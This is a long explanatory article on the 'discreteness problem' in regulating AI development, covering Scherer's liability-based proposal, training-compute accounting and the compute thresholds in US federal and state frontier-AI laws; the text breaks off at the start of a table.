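# The Discreteness Problem in Regulating AI Development

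## What the discreteness problem is and how regulatory triggers work

The discreteness problem arises in regulating artificial intelligence (AI) because many legal duties apply only when a single thing passes a certain size, such as one factory, one transaction, or one training run on one set of computers. People can make the parts of an AI system in different places and at different times, without coordinating and often without knowing of one another. A system built this way may never involve a single piece of work large enough to trigger those duties, even if the finished system is just what the legislature meant to regulate.

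The idea comes from the lawyer Matthew Scherer, who attributed much of the difficulty of regulating AI to how people research and develop it, rather than to the machines themselves, in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016).

### Scherer's four features

He named four features of that work. Discreetness means that developers can work with little visible infrastructure. Diffuseness means that the people working on a single component may be far away from one another. Discreteness, which he treated as closely related to diffuseness, means that the separate components can be made in different places and at different times without conscious coordination among their makers. Opacity is the possibility that a system's inner workings stay secret and are hard to reverse engineer.

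A discrete project comes in separate pieces, whereas a discreet one is hard to notice. A programmer who writes an entire system alone in a spare room is discreet but not discrete, while a company that assembles other people's software in an enormous data centre is discrete but easy to notice. Discreteness also differs from diffuseness, which means that the people working on a project are in different places. A single team with members on four continents is diffuse, but it can still consciously coordinate its work around a single plan. Regulators need ways to find out about discreet projects and a way to add up the pieces of discrete ones.

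Scherer's example is scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning code for the programming language Python. The code is on GitHub, a website where programmers share and edit software. By 18 April 2015, users had made more than 18,000 changes to it. On 2 April 2015 alone, nine users made nineteen changes. Scherer checked their profile pages and counted two people in Switzerland, two in France, one in the United States, one in India and two who gave no location. His count omits the ninth user. A contributor to such a library often has no way of knowing who will use it or for what. Someone else then combines it with other libraries that were developed separately and with off-the-shelf commercial parts to build an AI system. Scherer thought that few, if any, AI systems are wholly the work of their own developers.

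Scherer contrasted this with the major hazards of the twentieth century, such as nuclear technology, industrial pollution and the mass production of toxic substances. Those required facilities, equipment and labour that only governments and large corporations could afford, and staff had to work on site. Regulators therefore had little difficulty identifying who was creating a risk and where. AI work needs a computer and an internet connection, and Scherer pictured people doing it in a garage, a dorm room or the lobby of a train station.

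He claimed only that AI could develop this way, not that it would. Large companies were already buying AI firms (Google had paid $500 million for the British company DeepMind in January 2014), and he thought the most significant advances would probably come from highly visible firms that courts and regulators could identify. If computing power turned out to be crucial, governments and large corporations might be the only ones able to build strong AI for many years. Any law that regulates AI by the amount of computation used in training depends on computing power being crucial.

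The discreteness problem is Scherer's concept, but the name may well come from the legal philosopher John Danaher. The label appears in a box in Figure 1 of Scherer's printed article, a chart of the regulatory problems of AI, and in a blog post by Danaher. The post, Danaher (2015), *Is Effective Regulation of AI Possible?*, restated Scherer's argument as eight problems and warned readers not to confuse this one with the discreetness problem. It came out before the journal did. A sequel of 21 November 2015, Danaher (2015), *Is Anyone Competent to Regulate Artificial Intelligence?*, already refers to the eight problems and a diagram of them, while in January 2016 Conn (2016), in *Is the Legal World Ready for AI?*, still described Scherer's article as forthcoming. But Danaher was working from a draft that Scherer had dated 30 May 2015, and it is not clear whether the draft had the chart. The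 chart's spelling "capitalise" and its phrase "the likes of Nick Bostrom" are a small clue that Danaher made it, since both are a little odd in an American law review but would fit in Danaher's prose.

The two versions also differ in substance. In the body of his article, Scherer defines the problem as a lack of coordination among the makers. Danaher's version, in the copy of the post run by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), is that people may not appreciate the effect of combining existing components until after they have combined them. The chart is closer to Danaher's version. If the only trouble were a lack of coordination, a diligent official with a complete list of components could in principle work out what they would do together. But if nobody can tell what the components will do until someone combines them, a complete list is not enough.

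Neither Danaher nor Scherer thought discreteness was the worst of the four problems. Danaher picked diffuseness and opacity. Scherer thought the law could already deal with discreteness, because cars have long had parts from many companies and courts worked out long ago how to divide liability when several defective parts cause one injury. That reasoning suits lawsuits, which start from a finished product and an injury and work backwards, though Scherer conceded that even there some components may be years older than the project that used them, and their makers hard to blame. It works much less well for a rule meant to operate before anyone gets hurt, because the rule has to detect an accumulation while it is still happening, without a finished product to examine.

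### How developers build a model and measure the work

Scherer had code libraries and hardware in mind, but the parts that developers share now include entire trained models.

A language model is a program that uses a very large set of numbers, its parameters, to turn one piece of text into another. Training adjusts the parameters. In pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a short word or a fragment of one) across an enormous and varied body of text. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) treats this stage as the baseline for all later adaptation. Post-training is all the training that follows, including fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a program or a person scores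 them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The taxonomy lists separate objectives for post-training, which different people can pursue, including better multi-step reasoning, refusal of harmful requests and resistance to hostile inputs. It also covers adjustments to a model's raw output scores that don't change what the model has learned.

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, called the teacher. It can require little data. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some researchers have used as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model to fine-tune a highly capable one. Inference is running a trained model to answer a question or carry out a task, and inference compute is the computation this uses. A downstream modifier is anyone other than the original developer who changes a model. Here, "step" means any single act of development,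 such as a training run, a fine-tune, a merge of two models' parameters, or the addition of a tool like web search.

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. According to Scherer's article, a typical laptop in 2012 could perform 50 billion operations a second. At that speed, 10²⁵ FLOP, a figure that will come up again, would take more than six million years. China's Tianhe-2, the most powerful supercomputer he mentions, would have needed a little over nine years.

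Nobody has to count the operations one by one. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses the standard approximation for language models:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters active in the calculation, and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. Processing one token, called a forward pass, takes roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or 2N operations. Training also has to work out how each parameter contributed to the error and then correct it. *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) uses the rule of thumb that training takes about three times as much compute as the forward pass alone, which brings the total to about 6N operations per token.

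The formula shows how little compute later training steps can take. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) gives 15.6 trillion tokens for the pre-training of Meta's Llama 3 models and about 1 billion tokens for a typical specialised instruction dataset. For a model with 70 billion parameters, pre-training on 15.6 trillion tokens takes about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while fine-tuning on 1 billion takes about 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than one fifteen-thousandth as much.

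Officials can also count the same training compute in different ways. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* divides the compute for one common form of reinforcement learning into three steps: the model generates answers (one forward pass, or 2 × N per token), a reference copy evaluates them (another 2 × N), and a training update follows (6 × N). The total is 10 × N per token, so an official who counted only the updates would record six-tenths of the compute.

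These techniques weaken Scherer's hope that size would keep AI developers visible, though perhaps less than one might expect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that distillation, along with methods for spreading training over many sites, has made many projects less dependent on large centralised computing. But distillation needs a teacher model that somebody has already trained, so it cannot directly push the most capable models further. Whoever trained the teacher probably had a big data centre and a public profile. However, finding that company does not by itself put any duty on the person who distils the model.

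### The parts of a trigger

A trigger is the condition that brings a legal duty into force. Where the condition is a number, the number is a threshold. To write a trigger of this kind a legislature has to choose a unit of account (the thing it will measure: a training run, a model, a developer, a computing cluster), a measure (training compute, say) and a threshold T. Write m(s) for the amount that the measure assigns to a step s. The duty then applies to a unit if

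m(s₁) + m(s₂) + … + m(sₙ) > T

where s₁ to sₙ are all the steps that belong to that unit. An aggregation rule settles which steps those are. It might provide, for example, that a fine-tune counts together with the pre-training of the model underneath it, or that two subsidiaries of one company count as one developer. With no such rule, a lawyer has to read the answer out of the definition of the unit. Some laws attach their duties to a company because of its size or activity, whatever the size of any one model; these are entity-based rules, and they fit the same formula, with the company as the unit and its total activity as the sum.

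Legislatures care about what a system can do and whom it might hurt, but they use compute as a proxy because operations are easier to count. This is a reasonable way to write a rule. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, borrows an example from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer: a speed limit of 55 is far easier to follow and enforce than an instruction to drive safely, even though some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 40. Another advantage of compute is that a developer that has settled on N and D can calculate C before training starts, when there is still time to notify someone, whereas it can't test what the model can do until the model exists.

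But a stand-in can diverge from the purpose behind it. A rule is over-inclusive if it covers conduct it should leave alone, and under-inclusive if it misses conduct it should cover. The discreteness problem is mostly one of under-inclusion, and the formula shows three ways it can happen.

### Three ways for a trigger to fail

Steps can fall into different units. Suppose the unit is the developer, and six companies improve the same model in turn. The formula produces a separate sum for each company, each of which may be well below T, and never adds the six together. This can happen without any miscalculation or dishonesty. It is discreteness in Scherer's sense, applied to steps instead of components.

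A step can also add a good deal to what a system can do while adding nothing to the sum. If the measure is training compute, giving a model a search engine or more time to work through a problem before it answers adds nothing, because neither is training. Merging two models adds almost nothing. Averaging the parameters of two 70-billion-parameter models takes one addition and one multiplication per parameter, or about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations, which is roughly what one of those models uses to process a single token of text. A better rule for aggregating compute across companies would not help here, because these steps contribute little or nothing to the total.

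*The Governance Misspecification Problem* gives a good historical example of this. In the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, the United States Congress required royalties on equipment for making digital copies of music. Congress expected digital audio tape to become the standard in homes, and it defined a "digital musical recording" to exclude recordings on computer hard drives. The Rio, an early MP3 player, copied its music from a hard drive, and a federal appeals court held that the Act did not cover it, while acknowledging that this would gut the statute. The law was obsolete less than six years after it passed because its definition excluded the way people had started copying music.

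The remaining failure, Scherer's discreetness, is a step that the regulator cannot see. Unlike in the other two failures, the duty may well apply. The total computation can exceed T while the law is in force, without anyone who has the power to enforce it knowing. Sometimes the developer does not know either. A downstream modifier who starts from a published model may have no reliable figure for the computation that went into it, and so cannot tell whether the total exceeds T.

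Each of the three failures can happen without anyone intending to evade regulation. The six companies split the work because they have six sets of customers. A developer merges two models because merging takes few resources. A researcher goes unnoticed because she is working on ordinary equipment and no law requires her to report anything. A ban on deliberately splitting up work, however well drafted, would therefore miss most of these cases. People do also exploit gaps on purpose. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 barred the Soviet Union and the United States from placing nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union went on to develop missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit, which on the accepted reading meant that they had never been in orbit. Danaher also noted that a scattered team could use its spread across jurisdictions to escape regulation.

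### A worked example

Suppose the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. Five developers work on one model in succession, and each runs two training steps of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP before publishing the result for the next to pick up. The ten steps total 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the threshold. Whether any duty applies depends on whether compute is counted per step, per developer or across the whole model.

| Unit of account | Steps in the largest unit | Sum in FLOP | More than 10²⁵? |
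|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | 1 | 2 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Developer | 2 | 4 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Computing cluster, if two developers rent the same one | 4 | 8 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Model, with every step behind it | 10 | 2 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

No developer exceeds 4 × 10²⁴, or 40% of the threshold. If one company took all ten steps, it would reach 200% of the threshold under a rule that counts by developer, even though the final model would be exactly the same.

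The example assumes that each step builds on the model from the previous one. If the ten steps had produced ten unrelated models, no single system would have been trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and a rule that exempted all ten would be working as intended. Even when the steps do build on one another, total compute can overstate the model's abilities. A later fine-tune can undo part of what an earlier one taught, so ten steps of 2 × 10²⁴ operations may not yield as capable a model as one continuous run of 2 × 10²⁵. The total therefore justifies little more than having a regulator examine the model.

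The obvious fix is to count compute by model, including every step in its development. This works, but it raises the question of who owes the duty. After five steps the running total is exactly 10²⁵, which does not exceed the threshold. The sixth step takes it to 1.2 × 10²⁵. If the developers took their turns in order, the third developer crosses the threshold with that step, having contributed a third of the total. That company can comply only if it knows how much compute the others used. The regulator needs the same information. If it knew of only two of the five developers, it would count 8 × 10²⁴ and conclude that the model was below the threshold.

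Everyone who modifies the model after that inherits a total above the threshold. A student who fine-tunes it on a billion tokens, using perhaps 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, would have the same duty as a company that had trained the whole model. A legislature would presumably want to avoid this over-inclusion, most simply by disregarding steps below some minimum size. But the minimum is another threshold, which applies to each step separately. If the legislature set it at 10²¹ FLOP, the student would be free of the duty, but thirty thousand steps like the student's, which together exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, would add nothing to the total.

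## Scherer's proposal of certification and liability

Scherer built his proposal around liability, which applies when somebody is hurt, so it avoids most of the counting that makes thresholds awkward, such as adding up training runs. He wanted the United States to pass an Artificial Intelligence Development Act, under which a new agency would certify AI systems as safe. Certification would be voluntary, but victims would have to prove negligence in court only if the system that harmed them was certified.

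### How the Act would work

The legislature would set the scheme's aims and leave the technical work to the agency. That work includes writing a legal definition of AI, which legislators would have to ratify because it determines how far the agency's power extends.

A developer seeking certification would first test the system under the agency's rules. The developer would then give the agency the complete source code, a description of every hardware and software environment used in testing, the test results, and any other information relevant to safety. Agency staff would also run their own tests. They could certify a system only for certain settings, or only for use with particular safety procedures. New versions of a certified system would go through a faster process, perhaps modelled on the shortened approval process for generic drugs.

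The reason to apply for certification comes from tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation. A plaintiff suing over a certified system must prove negligence (a failure to take reasonable care) in its design, manufacture or operation. If she wins but every company involved is insolvent, she can claim the shortfall from a fund that the agency runs. Liability for an uncertified system is strict, so she must prove that the system caused her harm, but not that anyone was at fault. It is also joint and several, which means she can collect all of her damages from any one entity that helped to develop, distribute, sell or operate the system. That defendant can then sue the others for their shares (an action for contribution).

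Scherer treated research separately because every system is uncertified while its developers are working on it. His proposal exempted testing from strict liability as long as developers followed agency rules meant to keep the effects inside the laboratory. The rules might forbid tests on networked computers, robots, anything with access to a 3D printer, or systems above a certain computing power. Programs already in commercial operation twelve months before the bill's enactment would presumptively be exempt from the scheme, though the agency could set up a separate review for any that seemed dangerous.

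Courts would divide responsibility among the defendants under the ordinary rules of tort. If someone had modified the system since certification, a judge would hold a pretrial hearing to decide whether it still matched a certified version when it caused the harm and, if not, at what point it had departed from one. That point would separate the defendants with limited liability from those with strict liability, which would give people a reason to hesitate before modifying a certified system. The agency could also withdraw protection from a designer who sold to a distributor without a licence forbidding modifications.

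### Why the Act can do without a count of steps

The Act applies when a developer seeks a certificate, when a company sells or operates a system, or when a system hurts someone. In each case, someone has a reason to come forward, such as wanting a certificate, customers or compensation, or is already dealing with the public. In a lawsuit, the court has a finished system to examine and can make the parties hand over documents.

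In the earlier example, none of the five developers used more than 40% of the compute threshold. Under Scherer's Act, that percentage would be irrelevant. If their model was uncertified and injured someone, the victim could sue any of the five for the whole loss, just as she could sue a single company that had done all ten training steps.

The threat of such a suit also gives private companies a reason to check one another's work. A hospital that might have to pay for a defect in somebody else's code will want to know who wrote the code and how they tested it. Scherer expected joint and several liability to make some companies supervise their suppliers more closely or bring all development in-house. If they did, AI development would become less discrete.

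In the proposal, Scherer mentions discreteness explicitly only in a footnote. The law professor David Vladeck had suggested treating the companies behind a self-driving car as a common enterprise with shared liability. But American courts usually look for signs of a common enterprise, such as shared officers or offices, or mixed funds, and Scherer pointed out that the designers of an AI system's components may have no organisational relationship at all. He therefore based liability on each contributor's place in the chain of development or supply, which applies even if the contributors don't know of one another.

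Scherer's proposal still requires some counting, because a certificate covers a particular version of a system and someone has to decide how much change makes a new version. If every fine-tune counts as a new version, the agency will receive many applications for small adjustments. If small changes don't count, a long series of them could turn a certified system into one the agency never examined, and a judge would have to decide which change went too far. A limit on computing power in the testing rules would also be a threshold, with the usual question of whether several small tests count as one.

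### Car parts and large companies

Scherer based his confidence about discreteness on the precedent of car parts, but his own article gives a reason to doubt the comparison. A car has about 30,000 parts, but the people who design, supply and repair them understand how the parts interact. With AI, he thought, a defect might be undetectable even to downstream companies. A court can have good rules for dividing blame and still lack the evidence to apply them, because it has to estimate how much each contributor added to the risk before the accident.

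Scherer was also optimistic because he expected large, visible companies to lead AI development, and he has proved right about the most capable models. The supercomputer Tianhe-2, running at full speed, would need a little over six years to pre-train the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Few organisations have computers powerful enough to train such models, and California already imposes some duties specifically on "large" developers.

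But the forecast was about who could build strong AI, and it is much less useful for predicting who could modify it afterwards. Fine-tuning the same model on a billion tokens would take Tianhe-2 about three and a half hours. At present, a few very large companies do the first and most expensive step, while many people of widely varying means can do the later ones. This suits the Act in one respect, because an uncertified system will often have at least one rich contributor whom a plaintiff can find. But the contributors most likely to modify a certified model are often the least able to pay for any resulting harm.

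In the post that the IEET ran, Danaher explained why he ranked diffuseness and opacity as the most serious problems. Regulating a team spread across several countries requires international coordination, and he found the record on climate change and nuclear proliferation discouraging. He thought opacity would probably get worse as regulators began to use AI in their own decisions. However, he believed strict liability, combined with vicarious liability (responsibility for someone else's actions), could close the gap in liability that arises when nobody could have foreseen a system's behaviour.

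In the follow-up, which the IEET also published, Danaher complained that the Act neglected the difficulty of finding someone to regulate. He guessed that joint and several liability was Scherer's answer to this. It gives everyone involved a reason to seek certification, but it assumes that a scattered network of developers is trying to make something like a consumer product. If they build a system for their own use, there may be no seller or commercial operator for a victim to sue. Danaher also doubted that the agency could certify AI systems as safe if they act in ways their designers cannot anticipate.

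The objection about consumer products seems right, but the Act would still cover many cases. Scattered developers who want to make money must sell to somebody, and the buyer who uses the system is often in the same country as the person it injures. A plaintiff can sue that buyer even if she never identifies half of the programmers.

### A harm with four contributors

Suppose that a large American company trains a model and publishes it. An anonymous volunteer fine-tunes it, a small firm abroad combines the result with other software, and an American clinic buys the finished system and uses it to set drug doses. The system sets a wrong dose, causing a patient $10 million in losses. The large company can pay all of it, but the clinic can pay only $1 million, including its insurance. Nobody can find the volunteer, and the courts in the foreign firm's country will not enforce an American judgment.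 Suppose also that all four took reasonable care, and the fault appeared only when their work was combined.

| State of the system | What the patient must prove | What she collects |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever certified it | The system caused the harm | $10 million |
| The volunteer changed a certified model | The system caused the harm and, against the large company, negligence | $1 million |
| The whole system is certified and unchanged | The system caused the harm, and negligence | Nothing |

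If nobody ever certified the system, the patient can sue the large company alone and collect the full $10 million. Suppose the court assigns 20% of the responsibility to the company, 40% to the volunteer, and 20% each to the foreign firm and the clinic. The company can recover only $1 million, all of it from the clinic, so it ends up paying $9 million when its own share is $2 million. If each defendant owed only its own share, the patient would collect $2 million from the company and $1 million from the clinic. Joint and several liability thus moves the cost of the missing contributors from the patient to the richest defendant she can reach. The company will think this unfair and may stop publishing its models. A legislature that values freely shared models would see that as a drawback, but one that worries about how people use them might see it as a benefit.

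If the large company had certified its model before the volunteer altered it, the patient would recover $9 million less. The pre-trial hearing would find that the model departed from its certified version when the volunteer fine-tuned it. Strict liability would then fall on the volunteer, the foreign firm and the clinic, and the patient would collect only the clinic's $1 million. She could recover from the large company, the richest contributor, only by proving negligence, and the company was not negligent. The agency's fund would not help either, since Scherer meant it for certified systems whose makers are all insolvent.

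Scherer's licensing rule might solve part of this problem by taking protection away from a company that lets others modify its system. But he described it as a rule about sales to distributors and retailers, and a company that puts a model online for anyone to download has not sold it to either. A legislature could extend the rule to free publication, but the company would then presumably publish under a licence that forbade changes, and the anonymous volunteer could ignore that licence.

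It is also unclear whether the Act would apply to a volunteer who improves a free software library. Scherer applied strict liability to "companies" that develop, sell or operate uncertified AI, but in the next sentence he allowed plaintiffs to recover from "any entity" in the chain. An individual volunteer is not a company but might count as an entity, so a court could read the proposal either way. The broad reading would expose volunteers to ruinous claims over uses they knew nothing about.

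The patient's case is hardest if the whole system has a certificate and nobody has changed it. She must show that somebody failed to take reasonable care, but four reasonable pieces of work may combine to cause harm without any such failure. Even if one contributor had been careless, she would need to work out which. Herbosch, in *Beyond the False Dichotomy*, attributes this sort of difficulty to machine learning, because developers don't write the decision procedure themselves and often cannot explain its output. He recommends narrow duties, such as keeping good documentation, to support existing law. A dated record of each change would help a judge find the point at which a system departed from its certificate, but anonymous volunteers are the contributors least likely to keep one.

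There was also a dispute in California over how much legal protection a certificate should carry. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, a bill on independent AI audits, on 9 September 2026. According to the official summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version let private bodies certify models. In suits for injury or property damage, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield". It was stronger than the protection Scherer proposed, under which the plaintiff must prove negligence but doesn't have to overcome a presumption that the developer took reasonable care.

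Legislators later removed the presumption. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a suit over the development, modification or use of an AI system. It does not require developers to have an audit or impose strict liability on those without one. In the four-contributor case, a Californian court could therefore consider an audit of the original model but give it little weight because the volunteer had since changed the model. The patient fares better under this rule than under Scherer's dividing line, but the rule also removes most of the pressure that was meant to bring developers to the agency. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) records that the industry group TechNet had already complained that the January 2026 version lacked clear incentives.

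### Harms too large to compensate

Liability discourages carelessness only up to the amount a defendant can pay. Suppose a company worth $1 billion runs a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage, which is the probability multiplied by the loss, is $100 million. The company can lose no more than its $1 billion, so its expected loss is $100,000. A precaution that halved the risk would reduce the expected damage by $50 million but the company's expected loss by only $50,000. If the precaution cost $1 million, a company that cared only about money would not take it.

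Strict liability does not change this calculation, because the obstacle is the defendant's limited assets, not the difficulty of proving fault. Having many contributors tends to make the problem worse. Joint and several liability lets a victim collect from any of them, but a volunteer with $10,000 in savings still has only $10,000 at stake, however much damage the fine-tune might do. Compulsory insurance, which Scherer listed among the alternatives to his Act, would help with medium-sized losses, but insurers' funds are also limited, and a payment cannot compensate people who have died.

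Scherer accepted that if AI posed a catastrophic risk, a stricter system might be necessary, like the one for new drugs, which companies cannot sell until the US Food and Drug Administration approves them. Danaher went a little further. He thought anyone who expected an existential threat from AI was unlikely to see much value in the Act, though he said it was probably better than nothing.

In June 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed something close to the drug model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) quotes his proposal that qualified third parties test advanced models and that failing the tests be grounds to block or reverse a release. Scherer had withheld this power from his proposed agency because he feared it would stifle innovation.

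The power to block a release has an obvious advantage over a lawsuit when nobody could pay for the harm. But an official can block a release only if she knows about the model before it hurts anyone, and liability was attractive as an answer to discreteness because it doesn't require that knowledge. Amodei would require testing for models above a threshold of compute, but somebody would have to decide which training runs count towards it.

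## United States thresholds, from the training run to the developer

Since 2023, nearly all American lawmakers who set a compute threshold have chosen 10²⁶ operations. Some apply it to a single training run, some to a model and its larger fine-tunes, and some to all the computing that one developer puts into a model. California, New York and Illinois have since added a test of the developer's revenue.

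Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and later fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10²⁵, which would be unusually large for a fine-tune. The total is then 1.1 × 10²⁶, just above the threshold.

### Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It instructed the Secretary of Commerce to require companies to report on "dual-use foundation models", roughly large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The Secretary was to decide which models were powerful enough to report. Until then, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

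*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) pointed out that the order left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted. If "trained" covers fine-tuning, the company in the example is above the threshold. But researchers have no agreed way to measure training compute, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo et al.) reports that their estimates typically include only the final pre-training run. By that convention, the company used 9 × 10²⁵ operations and had nothing to report.

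The Commerce Department partly settled the matter in a proposed rule published on 11 September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). The rule defined training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power" and gave a form of fine-tuning as an example. But the duty to report applied to anyone conducting a "training run" of more than 10²⁶ operations, and no clause required separate runs to be added together. On the most natural reading, the company's two runs are separate and it still has nothing to report. A lawyer could argue that pre-training and fine-tuning are stages of one run, since the draft defined "training" and "training run" together. However, it would then be hard to say when a run ends, and a company that adjusted its model every month could be in the same run for years.

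As a partial backstop, the draft also required companies to report any computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations a second, and the department would question them about the models they were training. At its peak, such a cluster could perform 10²⁶ operations in under twelve days. The department would therefore have known about its owner even if every training run was below the threshold. This works best when the owner and the developer are the same company, because an owner that rents out its machines may know little about what its customers train on them.

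The draft also defined a company broadly, to include universities, research centres and any group of people "organized in some manner". That definition might cover a loose research collaboration, but not the contributors Scherer had in mind, who are not organised at all.

President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, while the rule was still only a proposal.

### California's vetoed bill

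California's legislature had meanwhile passed SB 1047, which set a separate threshold for fine-tuning. The bill defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Fine-tuning a covered model produced a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. The compute threshold for fine-tuning was 30% of the one for training, close to the one-third that the European Commission later chose for a similar purpose.

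Smaller changes produced a "covered model derivative". This class included exact copies, copies with smaller fine-tunes or other changes after training, and copies combined with other software. A copy with minor changes stayed legally tied to the original model, so the thousands of fine-tunes of a popular model would not each become a new covered model.

All of this assumes that the starting model was already covered. Pistillo and Villalobos concluded that fine-tuning apparently would not have counted if the starting model was trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The company in the example would therefore have had no duties, even if its fine-tuning had used as many operations as its pre-training, for a total of 1.8 × 10²⁶. A competitor that used 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations in a single run would have had a covered model, provided the run cost enough.

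A May 2024 version of the bill would have avoided this by also covering any model that a developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Under that test, the number and order of the steps would not matter. But before training, a developer can only guess how well a model will perform.

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations, or whether the state should "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors".

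### California's SB 53

Exactly a year later, California enacted SB 53, which still uses a computation threshold but counts more of the computation. The text is in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation, under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications the developer applies" to an earlier foundation model. In the example, the two runs now total 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, so the company has a frontier model.

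The duties, however, fall on a "frontier developer", which must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing to exceed the threshold. Suppose the company publishes its model after using 9 × 10²⁵ operations for pre-training, and a second company uses another 2 × 10²⁵ to fine-tune it. The result is still a frontier model, because the total includes the original run, but neither company appears to be a frontier developer. The state could argue that the second company's figure should include the original run, since the definition of a developer refers back to the definition of a model. That would be a strained reading of a clause about how much computing "the person has used".

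| Rule | One company does both steps | Two companies do one step each |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Commerce Department's draft | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| SB 1047 | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| SB 53 | Covered | Frontier model, but probably no frontier developer |

California's approach avoids one problem with counting by model, because a student who fine-tunes a frontier model on a billion tokens does not take on the duties of the company that trained it. But the same clause exempts a chain of substantial contributors. If the five developers in the earlier example had each done ten times as much training, their model would have taken 2 × 10²⁶ operations, twice California's threshold. Each developer would have used only 4 × 10²⁵, so none would have any duties.

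SB 53 also distinguishes frontier developers by size. All of them must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from their internal use of their models.

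The revenue test can only make this group smaller. A company with $50 billion in revenue that has never used more than 10²⁶ operations on one model is not a frontier developer, and so cannot be a large one. The legislature referred to affiliates only in the revenue test, so it explicitly combined the revenue of sister companies but not their computing.

The legislature evidently expected to revise these definitions. It accepted in its findings that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future, and that this might require new legislation. It told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027, and to consider whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered and whether outsiders can check. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation.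 According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an amendment removed that power, so changing the definition now requires a new law.

### New York and Illinois

As originally written, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered models distilled from one of those if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Neither California bill contained such a clause.

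New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, as the law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment removed the distillation clause and the $100 million cost test, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It also adopted California's $500 million revenue test for large developers.

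The lost clause could have covered a distilled model trained with one-twentieth of the compute in the main threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos put the cost of 10²⁶ operations at around $100 million, so the clause's $5 million would buy about 5 × 10²⁴. But the act's duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models, so a small laboratory that distilled somebody else's model would have had no duties. The clause would have mainly affected big developers that make smaller models from larger ones.

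Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the act's definitions and thresholds closely track those of California and New York. The act's main addition is an annual independent audit of large frontier developers, the first such requirement in the United States according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. An auditor who can read a company's training records might notice that several runs belong to one model, but would be less likely to find out about another company's work on it.

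California's act is in force as of October 2026, and the other two are due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes, however, that many of the Illinois duties begin only in 2028. All three acts may be vulnerable to federal action. Pozza, Scott and White explain that the Trump administration has pushed for a single federal law in place of differing state laws, and Alston & Bird expected it to challenge the states. If Congress displaced these laws without copying their definitions, it would remove their rules for adding fine-tuning compute to pre-training compute.

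### Four ways to get more from less training compute

Even a rule that adds up every training run will miss a powerful model that took little compute to train. Pistillo and Villalobos looked at four techniques that reduce the training compute a powerful model needs, estimated how much each could save, and proposed an adjustment to the thresholds for each. They wrote in January 2025, when the executive order was still their main American example.

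| Technique | Estimated effect | Proposed change to the 10²⁶ threshold |
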